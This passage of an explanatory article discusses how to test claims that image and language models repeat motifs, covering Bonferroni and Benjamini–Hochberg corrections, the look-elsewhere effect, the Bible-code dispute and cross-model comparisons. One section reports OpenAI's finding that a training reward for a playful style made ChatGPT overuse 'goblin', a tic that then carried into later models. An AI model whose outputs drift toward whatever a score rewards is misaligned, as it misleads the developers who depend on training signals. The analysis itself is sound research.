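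The same review describes a program called GAME, which hid an experimenter's real graph among 100 graphs simulated from a smooth curve. The first experimenter to try it judged two of the simulated graphs significant and dismissed the rest, including his own. Someone who finds a grid of pictures uncanny could hide it among 100 grids from control prompts and ask a friend to pick the strangest one.

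There is no single correct number of attempts to count. Grosso and colleagues note that a graduate student might count only the range of one analysis, while the director of a laboratory could in principle count every analysis at every experiment, so the same bump may be noteworthy to the student and unremarkable to the director. Grosso and colleagues recommend that researchers always state which attempts a correction covers. A user of an image generator might state that it covers only the 100 grids they made in March.

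### Corrections for a known number of tests

If the tester knows how many tests there were, several methods can correct for them. Suppose a tester compares eight prompts with controls and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.00625 | 0.01250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.00625 | 0.01875 |
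| 4 | 0.024 | 0.00625 | 0.02500 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.00625 | 0.03125 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.00625 | 0.03750 |
| 7 | 0.480 | 0.00625 | 0.04375 |
| 8 | 0.740 | 0.00625 | 0.05000 |

Without a correction, six of the eight prompts would count as significant at the 5 percent level. The Bonferroni correction divides 5 percent by the number of tests, which gives a limit of 0.00625, and only the first two prompts pass. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the chance of any false alarm among the eight prompts is at most 5 percent, no matter how the tests are related.

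This protection makes real motifs harder to detect when there are many tests. With 500 prompts, each p-value has to be below 0.0001. If the base rate is 5 percent and the tester runs 20 seeds per prompt, a prompt needs seven hits, compared with four for a single test. A prompt that really produces the motif 20 percent of the time would reach four hits in about 59 percent of tests but seven in only about 9 percent.

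The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure allows some false positives in order to find more real effects. It controls the false discovery rate, the average share of false positives among the results that the tester calls significant. The tester ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, and the limit for each is its rank divided by the number of tests, times 5 percent. The tester then finds the largest p-value within its limit and calls it and all smaller ones significant. In the table this is the fifth p-value, so five prompts pass. The third passes even though its p-value, 0.020, is slightly above its limit.

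The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works when the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way. The tester can allow for any kind of dependence by dividing the limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/8, or about 2.7, but then only the first prompt passes. Grosso and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate when screening for leads to test further, and controlling the chance of any false alarm when claiming a discovery. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore suitable for choosing which of 500 prompts to investigate, but announcing that a motif recurs for a particular prompt requires the stricter standard.

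Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the features tested tend to appear together. Suppose raters record 20 features in 20 suspect and 20 control pictures. Sunken eyes differ most, appearing in nine suspect pictures and one control picture. Shuffling the labels for this feature alone gives a p-value of about 0.4 percent, which Bonferroni raises to about 8 percent for 20 features. But sunken eyes may usually come with pale skin, dim light and a sad expression, in which case the 20 features give fewer than 20 separate chances of a false alarm.

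The maximum-statistic permutation test allows for this without requiring the tester to know how the features are related:

1. Compute the difference between suspect and control pictures for every feature, and write down the largest.
2. Shuffle the "suspect" and "control" labels, keeping each picture's features together.
3. Compute all 20 differences again and write down the largest, whichever feature it belongs to.
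4. Repeat the shuffle 9,999 times and use the earlier permutation formula, counting the shuffles whose largest difference was at least as big as the real one.

If the 20 features formed five independent groups of four, with the features in each group always appearing together and all as common as sunken eyes, the p-value would be about 2 percent. If all 20 always appeared together, it would stay at 0.4 percent. The counts of common features vary more by chance, so when some features are much more common than others, the tester should convert each difference to a p-value and record the smallest.

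Every shuffle has to go through the whole search. If the tester tried three definitions of Loab and kept the one with the largest difference, the program must do the same with each set of shuffled labels. Physicists at the CDF experiment followed this rule when they scanned 5,036 graphs for anomalies. They calibrated their most striking result by running the same scan on simulated data that contained no new particles.

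### The look-elsewhere effect

Physicists call the general problem the look-elsewhere effect. They compute a local p-value as if they had known in advance where a bump would appear, and a global p-value for a bump at least as large anywhere in the range they searched. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. When the ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson, the local p-value was 1.7 in a billion and the global one was 1.7 in ten million, so the trial factor was about 100.

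The Bonferroni correction does not suit such a search because mass is continuous. A physicist could test 100 masses or 10,000 in the same range, but neighboring masses use almost the same data, so the extra tests add few chances for a false alarm. Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, found a quick way to estimate the real number of chances.

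They simulate data without a particle, compute the strength of the apparent signal at each mass and count how often the resulting curve rises through a low level. A mathematical result by R. B. Davies then predicts how often the curve would rise through a much higher level. Measuring this directly at 5*σ* would take around ten million simulations. In their example, 100 simulations gave an average of 4.34 crossings, which corresponds to about 5.6 independent search regions. For strong signals, the trial factor is approximately

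*trial factor ≈ 1 + 1.25 × N × Z*

where *N* is the number of independent regions and *Z* is the local significance in standard deviations. For a 3*σ* signal in the example, this gives 1 + 1.25 × 5.6 × 3, or 22, which raises a local p-value of 0.27 percent to about 6 percent. The trial factor is larger than the number of regions because physicists also choose the mass within a region that best fits the fluctuation. Gross and Vitells compared their estimate with about a million simulations and found excellent agreement for strong signals.

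An image generator's guidance scale presents a similar problem. A user can try 1,000 slightly different values with the same seeds, but neighboring values will usually give nearly the same pictures, so multiplying the p-value by 1,000 would be far too strict. The formula above assumes a smoothly varying statistic with a known distribution. A count of Loabs from 20 seeds doesn't meet that assumption, so the maximum-statistic test is a better choice. It can be run by shuffling the labels repeatedly and rescanning all 1,000 values after each shuffle.

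The trial factor also depends on how narrow a bump the physicists look for. In a simple search, halving the width roughly doubles the factor, because more narrow bumps than wide ones fit into the same range. Similarly, a specific motif such as "a woman with triangles on her cheeks" is rarer than a broad one such as "a person", but a user might have noticed many more specific motifs than broad ones.

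### A single test on new outputs

The simplest remedy is to search freely, choose one claim, write down the rule for the motif and test it once on a confirmation set. This set consists of new seeds and, if the claim is about a kind of prompt, new prompts, none of them used in the search. The user then does not need to count earlier attempts. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) similarly distinguishes exploratory prompting, which looks for new behavior, from prompting studies, which vary prompts in a structured way to confirm a hypothesis.

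Suppose 500 prompts all produce a motif 5 percent of the time, and a user runs each with 20 seeds. There is a 72 percent chance that at least one prompt gives five or more hits, an apparent rate of 25 percent or higher. With 20 new seeds, that prompt will average one hit and has only a 1.6 percent chance of reaching the four needed for significance. Real effects also tend to look smaller on new seeds, because the search selects prompts whose first seeds happened to give many hits. The confirmation set should therefore be large enough to detect a smaller effect than the one first observed.

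If the supply of outputs is limited, for example because a company has withdrawn the model, the tester has to split the existing ones between discovery and confirmation, which reduces the power of the test. In the earlier example of a rise from 5 to 10 percent, setting aside half of 200 pictures for discovery would cut the power from 86 to 55 percent. If the model is still available, new pictures usually cost little, so the tester can make the confirmation set as large as necessary.

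The confirmation set works only once, because a tester who draws another set after a failure has started a new search. With five sets, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5 percent level is 23 percent. Outsiders can't easily detect these repeated draws. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* argues that traditional preregistration, in which researchers commit to a plan before the analysis, cannot protect studies that rely on language models, because anyone can try the prompts privately before registering them. It proposes registering the plan for the next model, which researchers cannot have tried yet. This would be a demanding test for a motif, because the motif would also have to recur in the new model's output.

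### The Bible-code dispute

The best-documented example of hidden choices undermining a careful test is a study of the Book of Genesis. In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis*, Witztum, Rips and Rosenberg (1994) studied words spelled by equally spaced letters, such as every tenth or every hundredth letter of the Hebrew text. Such words occur by chance in any long text. In Ted Kaczynski's "Unabomber" manifesto, for example, "mail" appears close to "bombs". Witztum et al. claimed that in Genesis, such words lie closer together than chance can explain when their meanings are related.

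To test this, Witztum and colleagues matched the names of 32 famous rabbis, who lived long after Genesis was written, with their dates of birth or death. The null model randomly reassigned the dates, so that most rabbis received someone else's. On the most favorable of four measures of closeness, only three of 999,999 random assignments did better than the real one. The real assignment therefore ranked fourth in a million, and the researchers multiplied that probability by four to correct for the four measures, which gave a p-value of 0.000016, or about 1 in 60,000.

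They had taken other precautions. They started with a list of 34 rabbis and calculated the published p-value only for a second list. They found no effect in *War and Peace*, the Book of Isaiah or scrambled versions of Genesis. The study thus had a permutation test, a Bonferroni correction and something close to a confirmation set. The journal's editor wrote that its referees were baffled and offered the paper to readers as a "challenging puzzle".

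*Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (McKay, Bar-Natan and colleagues, 1999) attributed the result mainly to the choice of names. Witztum and colleagues selected rabbis by the length of their encyclopedia entries, but many rabbis had several names, nicknames and acronyms, often with different spellings. Witztum and colleagues used fewer than half of the available names. Their Bonferroni correction accounted for the four measures they used, but not for their choices of names and spellings.

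To show how much freedom this left, two of the critics compiled another list for the same rabbis. They kept 83 of the original names, dropped 20 and added 29, and argued that every change was at least as defensible as the original choices. Their list gave a one-in-a-million result in the opening of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace* and nothing of interest in Genesis.

This is less surprising given that twenty choices between two spellings allow 2<sup>20</sup>, or more than a million, different lists. A person could find a favorable list without trying them all, by checking one name at a time and keeping the spellings that helped. The original result also depended heavily on a few names. Without the four most influential rabbis, it weakened from 1 in 60,000 to 1 in 30, and a single name out of 102 contributed a factor of ten.

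This showed only that selection could have produced the result. McKay and colleagues therefore varied many other apparently arbitrary choices, such as how to write the dates. They considered eight ways of writing a day and month in Hebrew, of which the original study used three. Among all 255 possible combinations of the eight, the study's choice gave the strongest result on two of their four measures and ranked third and sixth on the others. Most other variations also weakened the result. If the code were real, small changes should sometimes strengthen the result and sometimes weaken it. McKay and colleagues did not claim that anyone had tried all these variations, because selecting names that work well with one method can make other methods look worse.

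The original researchers attributed the names to an independent scholar, S. Z. Havlin, who later certified that he had prepared the lists on his own. Witztum objected that the *War and Peace* list broke the rules behind the original lists. The critics replied that most of these rules first appeared in a letter Havlin wrote about a decade after the lists. Regardless of who prepared the lists, the p-value assumed a fixed set of names, but no published rule determined which names to include.

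The random assignments were not a fully neutral comparison either. Some rabbis had more names and dates than others, so the number of word pairs varied between assignments. The real assignment produced more pairs than about 98 percent of the others, for reasons unrelated to the text of Genesis. McKay and colleagues could not establish how much this affected the result. The statistician Persi Diaconis had proposed a different permutation test in 1990, and two versions of it gave results hundreds of times weaker.

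Diaconis had also asked for a third sample of rabbis but did not get one. McKay and colleagues later ran new tests with the help of Simcha Emanuel, a specialist in rabbinical history. He compiled names for the same 32 rabbis without consulting the original lists, and the smallest of the four p-values was 0.233. For 26 rabbis on neither list, it was 0.404. He then studied the first list and applied its practices to a corrected version of the second, which gave 0.254. The critics pointed out some differences in style, and after he revised the names, the p-value was 0.066, including the correction for four measures.

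## Does the motif persist across model versions and across different models?

A new version of a model gives a tester outputs that nobody could have searched before its release, but it often comes with new instructions and a different mix of users. Another company's model may not provide independent evidence, because both models may have been trained on the same material. The best-documented motif to spread from one version to the next is the goblin in ChatGPT.

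### How OpenAI traced the goblins

The investigation began after users complained that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent.

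A larger increase followed with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis led to the "Nerdy" personality, with its 2.5 percent of responses and 66.7 percent of goblin mentions. To compare it with the rest of ChatGPT, each share of mentions has to be divided by the matching share of responses:

*rate ratio = (66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78*

A Nerdy response therefore contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblins as any other response.

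OpenAI's account gives no absolute rates. A rise of 175 percent multiplies a rate by 2.75, so mentions could have gone from 4 to 11 per million responses or from 4 to 11 per hundred. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the rise is in mentions per response or per word. Without these details, the tic is easy to exaggerate. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* says that by GPT-5.4 the tic was "showing up in almost every user conversation", which OpenAI does not claim. The ratio of goblin mentions in Nerdy responses to those in ordinary ones makes this implausible for goblins. If ordinary responses had averaged even 0.1 goblin mentions each, Nerdy responses would have averaged almost eight.

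The ratio of 78 could partly reflect who chose the Nerdy personality, since people who want a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March 2026, which helps test this. If the personality was responsible, and its users then got the same kind of answers as everyone else, mentions should have fallen by about two thirds. If the users' questions were responsible, retiring the personality should have made little difference. OpenAI reports a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking and attributes it to the retirement.

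Better evidence comes from the model's training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. OpenAI used Codex, its coding assistant, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. One score, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality, was higher for the answers with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets. Because the task was the same, the subject of the question can't explain the difference.

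If mentioning creatures had made no difference to the score, answers that mentioned them should have scored higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets there were, but 76.2 percent requires at least 21, with creature answers scoring higher in 16. If the datasets are independent, 16 or more out of 21 would happen by chance about 1.3 percent of the time, and the same percentage across more datasets would be even less likely. The comparison doesn't show whether the word itself raised the score, because answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. OpenAI's own explanation is that training rewarded a playful style and some of the rewarded examples happened to contain the tic.

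OpenAI applied this score only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but goblins also appeared without them. The company therefore tracked goblin mentions under both conditions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate with the instructions had tripled from 2 to 6 percent, a rate of 0.03 percent without them would have risen to about 0.09 percent. These were training samples, so a change in ChatGPT's users can't explain the rise.

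The habit could then pass to later models, because developers reuse some model-written answers as training examples. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company identified the cause. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, but it used the two words more than GPT-5.4 did.

This explanation is well supported, but the evidence doesn't come from a controlled experiment. A direct test would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether they receive the Nerdy score. OpenAI removed the score and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if the next model mentions goblins less often, either change could be responsible.

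The starting date is also uncertain. OpenAI says the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. The blog Ace Linguist (2026) reports goblins and gremlins in old chats from GPT-4o onward, although its author was unsure which model had written some of those chats. If GPT-5 already overused the word, the 175 percent rise understates how far GPT-5.1 departed from ordinary usage.

### An outside test that found few goblins

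The public learned of the goblins in April 2026, when a user posted part of the system prompt for GPT-5.5 in Codex. A system prompt contains instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), the GPT-5.5 prompt included an instruction never to talk about goblins, gremlins or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant to the request.

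A day later, the blog post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* reported an attempt to reproduce the habit. Its author asked five versions of GPT a few short questions, ten times each, both with the Codex prompt and with no system prompt. Without a system prompt, the numbers of answers mentioning goblins were as follows:

| Question | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
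| Name a creature that starts with G | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Favorite word that starts with G and ends with N | 0 | 0 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| What would you discuss about fantasy and adventure? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The post cited this as evidence that training had not caused the goblins, because a trained habit should have shown up here. OpenAI published its explanation soon afterward, and a commenter on the post then conceded that the blogger Scott Alexander, who had blamed a quirk of training, was right.

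The test used the wrong prompts. In the output of OpenAI's models, goblins appeared mostly in metaphors, such as a "little goblin" in an explanation of something else. A one-word answer has no room for a metaphor, and a question about creatures makes the model choose an animal. The fantasy question allowed a longer answer, but it made goblins a literal topic. A better test would have used the kind of request that led to the complaints, such as a request to explain a software bug in a playful tone.

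The results for GPT-5.2 show how much the two measures can differ. It chose "goblin" as its favorite word eight times out of ten, while GPT-5.5 never did. If the two versions were equally likely to choose it, a difference this large in that direction would occur only about once in 2,800 repeats of the comparison. The difference on this question is therefore probably real. Yet OpenAI wrote a special instruction because of GPT-5.5's goblins, so a tester can get a statistically convincing result without measuring what they meant to measure.

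Half of the test also used the Codex prompt, which forbids goblins unless they are relevant. On the fantasy question, none of the 50 answers with that prompt mentioned goblins. The models may have had no habit of mentioning them, or they may have followed the instruction.

Ten answers were also far too few. Finding no goblins in ten answers is compatible with a true rate as high as 26 percent. If a version mentioned goblins in one answer out of 200, ten answers would contain none about 95 percent of the time. To detect a 2.75-fold rise from 0.2 to 0.55 percent with 80 percent power, a tester would need about 3,800 answers from each version, preferably each to a different request.

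One reader of the post had the opposite experience. Their GPT-5.5, which had instructions to use wry humor, mentioned goblins. After the reader said they liked this, goblins appeared in every other turn. The first mention is relevant evidence, but the later ones resemble the pictures Swanson made from Loab, because the conversation already contained the goblins and the reader's approval.

*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* also quotes a message from Arena, a site where people compare answers from different models. Arena had plotted how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words, and said the plot confirmed the habit. It also said it had no instruction against gremlins, so its GPT-5.5 answers were not subject to the restriction in Codex. These answers are better evidence of whether the habit persists across versions than answers to three short prompts, because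 they came from a wide range of real requests. However, the message includes no counts by model, so it supports the trend but doesn't show how common the words were.

### Keeping everything else the same

A fair comparison changes only the model version. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, came close to this when they compared older and newer language models. They took texts that other researchers had generated in 2024 with six models and gave the same prompts to six newer ones. They used the same system prompt, matched the known settings, and asked each new model for 1,000 texts on each of four topics. They also reran one of the old models, Mistral-7B, to check whether their setup reproduced the earlier results.

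One of their measures was the number of contractions, such as "don't" and "it's", in texts about health misinformation:

| Model | Contractions per million words |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 120 |
| GPT-4o | 1,085 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 1,236 |
| Claude Haiku, 2024 texts | 2,550 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30,612 |
| Mistral-7B, 2024 texts | 2,956 |
| Mistral-7B, two reruns | 3,631 and 3,688 |

The reruns show how much the rate can change when the model does not. They nearly agree, but both are more than 20 percent above the original. Rudnicka and Juzek suggest that changes in the software used to run the model could account for a small stylistic shift between the runs, and the same may apply here. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini differ by only 14 percent, which is weak evidence of a change between versions. The twelvefold rise in Claude Haiku is far too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

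The detector also needs checking for each version. Rudnicka and Juzek found that the models used eight different characters as apostrophes, so their first searches missed some contractions. If an old version wrote straight apostrophes and a new one wrote curly ones, contractions would seem to disappear in a search for only the straight kind.

Response length also differs between models. On this topic, GPT-3.5 wrote about 300 words per text and GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,260. A word that both models used once per 10,000 words would appear in about 3 percent of the shorter texts and 12 percent of the longer ones. A tester who counts the responses containing the word would see a fourfold increase even though both models used it at the same rate.

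For the same reason, each version needs its own baseline. If mentions of goblins rise by 175 percent, the tester should also measure the change in the 50 control creatures suggested earlier. If these become 30 percent more common, perhaps because the new version uses more metaphors, goblins have risen by a factor of 2.75 / 1.3, or about 2.1, relative to the controls. Similarly, if a new version of an image model draws people twice as often as the old one, any particular woman may also appear twice as often.

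Counts from a live service can also change because its users change. Suppose 7.8 percent of Nerdy responses mention a goblin, compared with 0.1 percent of all others. If Nerdy's share of responses grows from 1 to 2.5 percent, the overall rate rises from about 0.18 to 0.29 percent, an increase of 65 percent, although the model is the same. The tester can correct for this by calculating the rate separately for each personality and kind of request, then combining the rates in the same proportions for both versions. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected the 175 percent figure in this way.

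System prompts have to match as well. Comparing GPT-5.5 in Codex with GPT-5.4 elsewhere would mix the effect of the version with that of the creature ban in Codex's system prompt. OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the ban, so a tester can isolate the ban's effect by running GPT-5.5 with and without it on the same requests.

Finally, the tester has to know which model produced each answer. Xiaomi released its language model MiMo-V2.6-Pro on September 22, 2026, and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version that repeated itself less. Someone who collected answers on September 24 and 26 would have tested two models without knowing it. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend recording the exact model identifier, the time of each request, the system prompt and the reasoning setting. Some identifiers include a release date, which makes them safer than a name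 that always leads to the latest release, but even these don't guarantee that the company leaves the model unchanged.

The tester can check for a silent replacement by sending the same 200 ordinary prompts every day and tracking the length of the answers and the frequency of some common words. A sudden shift suggests that the service has changed, though a small update may go unnoticed. If both versions are still available, sending requests to them in random order is better, as with suspect and control prompts.

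### The disappearance of Crungus

In June 2022, the comedian Guy Kelly typed the invented word "Crungus" into the image generator Craiyon and repeatedly got a hairy, monstrous humanoid. Other users tried the word and variations of it. The prompt "Krampus", the name of a horned figure in Alpine folklore, gave different pictures. This was a useful control because it weakened the obvious explanation that Craiyon was treating "Crungus" as "Krampus".

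The creature reportedly disappeared when Craiyon introduced its second version in 2023. This is plausible but unverified, because no one seems to have published counts from the two versions. As with Loab, a few pictures without the creature would not show that it had gone.

Even a confirmed disappearance would not make Kelly's original observation wrong, because an invented word has no fixed meaning for a new model to preserve. As with the birds string in DALL-E 2, the result may depend on familiar fragments, such as "-rungus", and new training can change what a model associates with them. A tester with access to both versions could run "Crungus" and 50 other invented words, with 20 seeds each. If every word produces different pictures in the second version, the change is general. If only Crungus loses its creature, the cause is more specific, such as the developer filtering the word or the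 pictures.

### Seven hundred loops and twelve motifs

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) looked for motifs that appear whatever the starting prompt. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, LLaVA described the picture in up to 50 words, and the description became the next prompt. They did 700 runs of 100 rounds each, starting from 100 very different prompts at each of seven temperature settings for the descriptions.

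The subjects changed greatly. One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents and ended with a luxurious red room. The final descriptions had an average cosine distance of about 0.85 to 0.87 from their starting prompts (0 means that two embeddings point in the same direction). Two different starting prompts were about 0.90 apart, so by this measure the final descriptions kept very little of the original subjects. The final pictures often showed stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial rooms or cities at night. The researchers called them "visual elevator music" and counted 12 motifs.

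This design avoids the main weakness of Swanson's later images, which came from chains that began with a picture of Loab. These runs began with unrelated scenes, so a lighthouse at the end of many runs can't come from one they all had at the start. Each run still counts as only one observation, however long it is, because every picture depends on the one before. The 700 runs also share 100 starting prompts, so they contain less information about prompts in general than runs from 700 different prompts would.

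The evidence for exactly 12 groups is weaker than the evidence from the pictures themselves. Hintze and colleagues converted the final descriptions to embeddings and grouped them by k-means, which divides data into a number of groups set by the user and places each item in the group with the nearest center. They chose the number with the elbow method, which adds groups until adding more reduces the spread within groups only slightly. That point, the elbow, can be hard to locate, and k-means would produce 12 groups even from descriptions with no natural groups.

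Their results show the difficulty. When they analyzed each temperature separately, the method mostly produced between 15 and 20 groups, but when they analyzed all seven together, it produced 12. The researchers interpret this as overlap between the temperatures. But combining collections can't reduce the number of distinct motifs, so the lower number must mean that the groups became broader. Some were very broad, such as one for natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting.

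The article gives no chance baseline for the 12 groups. Researchers could build one by having LLaVA describe 700 pictures that Stable Diffusion XL made directly from varied prompts, then clustering the descriptions in the same way. If these descriptions formed groups about as tight as those from the end of the loops, the 12 groups would be weak evidence of convergence. The instruction to LLaVA to use "vivid, artistic terms" may also encourage storms and dramatic light, so a control set of loops should use an instruction to describe the picture plainly.

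To test whether the result depended on the two programs, the researchers combined four image generators with four describing programs and ran each of the 16 pairs from 40 starting points. They report that all the pairs again ended in groups of similar images, with slight variations. Their statistical analysis measured how much the descriptions changed from one round to the next. The choice of describing program explained 13.6 percent of the variation in that measure, and the choice of image generator explained 0.2 percent. These figures don't show how many of the 12 motifs each pair reached, which we would need to know to claim that the pairs share motifs.

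The 16 pairs are not independent tests either, because some of the models are related. One of the image generators, SSD-1B, is a compressed version of Stable Diffusion XL, and three of the four describing programs belong to the LLaVA family or closely follow its design. In *Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models*, Dogan, Weiss and colleagues (2026) found another kind of drift in similar loops, toward younger people and, mainly in pictures of emotions, toward people who looked female. They also used LLaVA for the descriptions, so some of the drift in both studies could come from LLaVA.

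### Similar answers from different language models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) make the largest claim of agreement between language models. They gave 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25, with 50 answers per request from each. The average embedding similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth, and models from different companies shared whole phrases in an advertisement for phone cases. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

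These similarities are higher than those between answers to unrelated requests, which were between 0.1 and 0.2. Some of this difference is expected whatever ideas the answers contain, because two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Jiang and colleagues describe the lower figure as a reference for the scale, not as a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a more demanding null model from the original answers of 43 of the models. They compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was 0.72 when they identified the ideas by clustering and 0.70 when they used labels from a language model, almost as high as the lowest average similarities between models in the original study.

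Jiang and colleagues found that 61.2 percent of pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Among pairs with different ideas, 20 or 32 percent exceeded 0.8, depending on how Schaeffer and colleagues identified the ideas. High similarity was about two to three times as common in the original study as in this new baseline. The models tend to repeat one another, but less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

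Jiang and colleagues described two visible groups of answers, one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers, but rivers were even more common than this implied. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the answers of the 43 models, 90.2 percent mentioned a river and 3.3 percent mentioned weaving. Time was also an unusually favorable example, because in a separate experiment with 15 newer models and 12 topics, answers from individual models varied least on time.

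Neither study shows that people would give more varied answers than the models. Comparing time to a river is an ancient and very common metaphor, so people might often choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. Without a human baseline, a tester can say that the models' answers converge on the river, but not that they are more alike than people's answers would be.

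### Why several models may count as one witness

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models resemble one another because developers use overlapping data or train on text that other models wrote, but they did not test these explanations. Either would weaken the argument that a motif must be important because several models produced it. Three models trained on the same pictures don't provide fully independent evidence, just as three newspapers that reprint the same agency report don't provide independent accounts.

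Suppose each of three models has a 10 percent chance of picking up a motif. If they do so independently, all three will show it in about 1 in 1,000 cases. Now suppose they all train on the same collection of pictures, which has an 8 percent chance of favoring the motif. If it does, each model picks up the motif 90 percent of the time, and otherwise only 3 percent of the time. Each model's overall chance is still about 10 percent, but all three now show the motif in about 5.8 percent of cases, almost 60 times as often as when they were independent. Once the first model has shown it, the second will do so about two times out of three.

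The formula for the effective sample size, introduced earlier for prompts, also works for models. If *k* models have a correlation *ρ* in whether they show the motif, then

*effective number of models = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

With a correlation of 0.5 between models, 25 models count as about 1.9 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise this above 2. The correlation is hard to estimate for a single motif, but even a moderate value greatly weakens the evidence from a long list of models.

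Successive models from one company provide especially weak independent evidence that a motif recurs. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 both used goblins too often, but the examples used to train GPT-5.5 already contained many goblins, which could explain its habit without any new cause. Image generators can share training pictures, text encoders or parts of their design, and related models can produce similar pictures when given the same seed. If Loab appeared in two generators trained on LAION's images, horror posters in that collection could explain both appearances.

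A tester who finds Loab unusually often in ten models, each with its own control prompts and new seeds, has shown that Loab recurs in those ten, even if the models are related. But if they are related, the ten results aren't independent evidence that Loab would appear in any model, or that she arose separately in each.

To get more independent evidence, a tester should choose models from different developers, with as little overlap in training data and components as possible, and count closely related models as one family. Public information is often too limited to do this well. With an open model, researchers can train two copies from scratch, one with the pictures or text suspected of causing the motif and one without. If the motif appears only in the first copy, and the result holds when they repeat the training with new random starting values, they have good evidence that the motif came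 from that material.

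## What should a report contain, and what do viral claims leave out?

Nobody outside can say how often Swanson's prompt produces Loab, partly because she never published her settings or the pictures without the woman in them. The arguments over Crungus and the DALL-E 2 strings also drag on for lack of such details. To repeat a test of a recurring motif and judge its result, a reader needs ten pieces of information:

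| What to report | The error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Exact model, version and date | Testing a different program that has the same name |
| Full prompts and all settings | Crediting the model with something the prompt requested |
| How the tester drew the seeds | Mistaking the effect of one starting noise for a habit of the model |
| Every output, including the misses | Raising the rate by leaving pictures out |
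| The rule for the motif, and who applied it | Widening the motif until it fits |
| The null model | Calling an ordinary frequency surprising |
| How many prompts, settings, models and motifs the tester tried | Presenting the best of many attempts as the only one |
| The unit of analysis | Treating 50 pictures from one prompt as 50 pieces of evidence about prompts |
| The interval around the rate | Treating a rough estimate as exact |
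| The result on a confirmation set | Announcing a fluke of the search |

Some entries will have to be "unknown", but these are still useful. If a user writes "at least 200 prompts, no record kept", readers know they can't correct for the search and should rely on the confirmation result alone.

The outputs should go online with the claim, because promises to share them later are unreliable. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of 1,792 papers in biomedical journals whose authors had offered to share their data on request. In 1,669 cases (93 percent), they did not share it.

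A list like this may also change what people publish. According to Kapoor and colleagues, about half of the papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. The organizers introduced a checklist the next year, and the share rose to over 75 percent, even though sharing was still optional. Other changes between the two years may explain part of the increase.

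### What existing standards lack for motif claims

Testers can borrow from the reporting standards of several research fields. The best known is preregistration, which suits the confirmation stage because a dated public plan can fix the rule for the motif, the null model, the sample size and the threshold. But the plan can be vague, and it need not mention the hundreds of prompts that led to the claim. As noted earlier, the tester may also have already tried the "new" test in private. If the model is hosted, the company may update it between the plan and the test.

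REFORMS is a 32-item checklist, agreed on by 19 researchers, for studies that use a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Several items apply directly to motifs. Researchers should state the population their claim is about, explain which samples they excluded, give uncertainty estimates and name the contexts in which they don't expect the finding to hold. The claim that "Loab keeps appearing", for example, would be much clearer if it specified the population of images it covers.

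Other items on the checklist deal with problems that a motif test doesn't have, such as information leaking from the test data into a model's training. The checklist has no separate item for random seeds or the number of prompts tried. The closest items cover how researchers chose among the models they trained. Kapoor and colleagues also expect the checklist to be less useful for searches through vast and complex spaces, such as the search for new materials. Looking for strange figures in an image generator is a similar search.

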